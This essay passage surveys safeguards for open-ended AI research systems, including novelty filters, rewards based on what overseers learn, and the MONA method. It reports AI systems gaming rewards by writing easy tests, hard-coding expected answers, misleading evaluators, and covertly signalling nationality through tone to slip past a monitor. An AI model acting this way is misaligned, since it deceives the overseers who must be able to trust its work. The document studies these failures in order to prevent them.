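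*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reverses the arrangement by making novelty the entry requirement and quality the goal. AI agents proposed ways to reduce two faults in language models, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and power seeking. In one version, the agents could test a proposal only if another language model with web search rated its surprise above 60. The winning methods were more novel than a human idea and those from an unfiltered search. They also beat the unfiltered search's methods on sycophancy and matched them on power seeking.

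In these two tests, the designers got more novelty without rewarding it or losing quality. An agent gained nothing from being stranger than the filter required, so it had one less reason to pursue strangeness for its own sake. But it could resubmit rejected proposals without limit, so it might have got an ordinary idea past the judge by rewording it.

### Paying for what overseers learn

Learning progress usually rewards a system for improving its own predictions. A designer could reward it for improving the overseer's instead:

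reward = overseer's errors before studying the artifact − overseer's errors afterwards.

For example, an engineer predicts which of 20 bridge designs will fail and gets 8 wrong. After studying a new theory from the system, the engineer tries 20 other designs of similar difficulty and gets 3 wrong, so the system receives a reward of 5. Noise would receive no reward because the engineer would learn nothing from it. Exploration, recombination and transformation can all earn a reward if the overseer can follow them.

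This safeguard takes time, and it leaves good ideas unrewarded if people can't yet understand them. A correct but very long proof would earn no reward until someone had worked through enough of it to learn something. Even grandmasters who had studied AlphaZero's ideas failed to match most of its moves.

People can also learn from an artifact without noticing that it is dangerous, as physicists did with X-rays. A system might also teach them something false. Sheth and colleagues warn that language models can learn to mislead the people who evaluate them. Testing the engineer's predictions against real failures protects against this better than asking whether the explanation was convincing, but the tests cover only what somebody chose to measure.

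### Approval of each step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose rewarding an agent for steps that an overseer expects to be useful. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours early steps that lead to high rewards later, even if nobody understands why they do. Under MONA, later rewards don't affect how the agent learns to take a step:

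reward for a step = its immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of its future usefulness.

In one experiment, an agent wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for writing correct tests, even if they were too easy, and another when its program passed them. The numbers here are invented.

| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the program | Total under ordinary training | Reward for the first step under MONA |
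|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Very easy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests, while MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer them. In the experiment, both agents received the same feedback, but only the ordinarily trained agent learned to write easy tests. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests.

Another agent had to summarize loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide from its summary alone. The researchers had set up the task so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor for mentions of nationality detected almost nothing. The MONA agent didn't learn to do this, and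 it scored about as well as anyone could without knowing nationality.

MONA also discourages brilliant surprises. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, since experts at first took it for a blunder. MONA still rewards exploration and recombination when the overseer can see the point of each step, and transformation if the system can make a good case for it in advance. It doesn't reward ideas whose value shows only in the results. In Go this restriction has no benefit, because winning is a reliable measure of success. When the measure may be wrong, the restriction also blocks plans that only appear to succeed.

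MONA can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as a program that recognizes the test questions and prints the expected answers. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough to judge, which may mean very small steps for a very capable agent. MONA also fails if approval depends on results. When the researchers let a frozen model finish each loan decision and based approval on the outcome, the agent again learned to signal nationality.

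Designers can choose how strictly MONA's overseers judge each step. In the strictest version, overseers approve a step only if they could complete the plan themselves. A looser version asks them only to predict whether the step will help the agent. They could also consult a prediction market or commission a research team. In the loosest version, they carry out the whole plan and reward the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Looser versions generally allow more surprising ideas and more reward hacks. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because monitoring could still catch most problems and the potential harms were limited.

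### Human selection and adaptive overseers

People can also choose which artifacts the system builds on, as Picbreeder's users did. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) combines human selection with automated novelty search, partly because novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains. Ecoffet and colleagues note that in early experiments such combinations made the search more efficient, and they propose testing whether the combinations also make its products safer.

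Human selection rewards whatever the selectors notice and like. This can include any kind of novelty, but the grant reviewers' low scores for unusual proposals suggest that selectors would reject many strange ideas. Human selection is also slow. According to Sheth and colleagues, the program FunSearch needed about a million iterations to find a useful new rule for packing items into bins. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 2,800 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. Sheth and colleagues suggest having lightweight automated monitors screen everything and send only the worrying cases to a person. If the monitors sent 1%, the person would need 28 hours, but would never see a danger the monitors missed.

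Automated overseers could keep learning alongside the system, which would help them judge artifacts that didn't exist when they were built. This safeguard leaves the most room for transformation, but the system may learn to evade its overseers. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Their loan experiment is not clear evidence of this, though, because the agent still hid nationality in its tone when they accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it.

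An overseer and a system that learn only from each other may also drift together. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that a group of AI agents can't have continuous self-improvement, complete isolation and unchanging safety all at once. In their model, the agents train only on their own output. Write I for the amount of information the agents hold about human safety standards. Without outside correction,

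I(next round) ≤ I(this round).

Under this inequality, the information can stay the same, but Wang and colleagues add that finite samples miss rare cases. If an important kind of response makes up one in 10,000 outputs, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and then nothing in the next round of training preserves it. The argument assumes the system is isolated, so it supports regularly giving adaptive overseers human judgements and real-world results.

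### Finding good items without trying forbidden ones

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark that would measure how much novelty a search loses under a safeguard. They call the problem selective discovery. In one version, a MAP-Elites search must find high-scoring artifacts for every niche on a wanted list without ever discovering one for a niche on a forbidden list. In a simpler version, novelty search must find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes the robot into a wall.

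The word "ever" makes this much harder than ordinary filtering, which can test an artifact and then discard it. Suppose again that one of the six carbon skeletons, the square with both diagonals, is explosive. The search should find the other five. Four atoms allow six possible bonds, and the square with one diagonal uses five of them, so adding the sixth produces the explosive skeleton. A search that tests each skeleton after building it would detect the danger only once the explosive one existed. A safe search has to predict the danger from the five-bond skeleton and not add the last bond.

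A long search will probably try something forbidden unless forbidden candidates are very rare. If one candidate in 1,000 is forbidden, a search that tries 100,000 candidates will try about 100 forbidden ones on average. For a 95% chance of trying none, no more than about one candidate in two million can be forbidden.

The benchmark would let researchers compare safeguards by counting the wanted items each one finds and the forbidden items it tries. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that a search might exploit relationships between niches, for example by avoiding the neighbours of forbidden ones. But the search receives the forbidden list in advance, so a perfect score would not show that it can recognize unlisted harms. How much a mistake matters also depends on what trying an item involves. A simulated crash does no damage, but a usable design for a nerve agent is dangerous as soon as somebody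 can read it.

### Do safety, speed and novelty conflict?

Sheth and colleagues say that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. They call this a structural feature of open-ended search but offer no proof. Their example is OpenClaw, which reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days while its registry of add-on skills grew past 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. This shows that a system can grow faster than its security, but without a slower system for comparison, we can't tell how much the speed contributed to the vulnerabilities.

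A simple calculation supports the claim better. Suppose an overseer has 40 hours a week, and a familiar artifact takes one hour to review while a strange one takes eight. The overseer can review 40 familiar artifacts or 5 strange ones. If the system produces 20 strange ones that week, reviewing them would take 160 hours, so the overseer must slow the system down, ask for more familiar work or let some artifacts through unchecked. Oversight and novelty therefore conflict when overseers have no time to spare, but better oversight can ease the conflict. In this example, three more overseers would be enough, and so would a tool that cut the review time for a strange artifact to two hours.

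The strict claim fails for machine-checked mathematics, at least for theorems whose main danger is being wrong. Lean could check the Unique Games proof even though the proof's code was strange, and Lean's maintainers were confident in the Riemann hypothesis proof by the day after it was announced. Neither novelty nor speed made these proofs less reliable.

The conflict arises again when people have to judge what a theorem means, as with the Yang–Mills proof, or what someone could do with it, as with Anthropic's lattice results. Each of these judgments took weeks of review, although Lean could check the proofs.

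### Competing advice

Which safeguards make sense depends partly on how much transformation a designer wants, and Schapiro and colleagues want a great deal. They propose AI "super-scientists" that read a field's literature, draw a graph of its axioms and rules, identify open problems, and suggest an idea together with the change it makes to the graph. They argue that showing each change makes the system easier to interpret. An overseer could use the graph to find what needs rechecking, but the plan has no step for judging harm. Schapiro and colleagues also say the theory may work best in formal fields such as mathematics and computer science.

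In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi also favour transformational output. They argue that less derivative work is more likely to complement human work than to replace it, and poses fewer risks to intellectual property. They are much more cautious about giving agents their own motivation. They warn that an agent that truly enjoyed some tasks more than others might pursue something useless and escape human control, and that one that set its own goals and reward functions might stop being a useful tool. In Wiggins's terms, they would welcome new space rules but want people to keep control of the evaluation rules.

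Sheth and colleagues would set limits according to the stakes. They would allow more freedom in art and games, slower and more cautious exploration in drug discovery and medical diagnosis, and little novelty in autonomous driving, where speed and reliability matter most. This conflicts with a general policy of seeking changes to axioms, since a new theory of how drugs work might be the most valuable discovery and the hardest to check. The stakes can also be hard to judge in advance, as they were for the drug company's chemists, who had never considered that their software could design poisons.

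Other researchers see open-ended search as an aid to safety, because it can generate varied attacks that expose a model's weaknesses before release. Sheth and colleagues consider this an important argument for open-ended methods, but reply that the same methods can produce failures that are harder to predict. A search for attacks also reverses the aim of the selective discovery benchmark, because it is rewarded for finding the forbidden items. Overseers therefore need to contain the search and control who sees its results.
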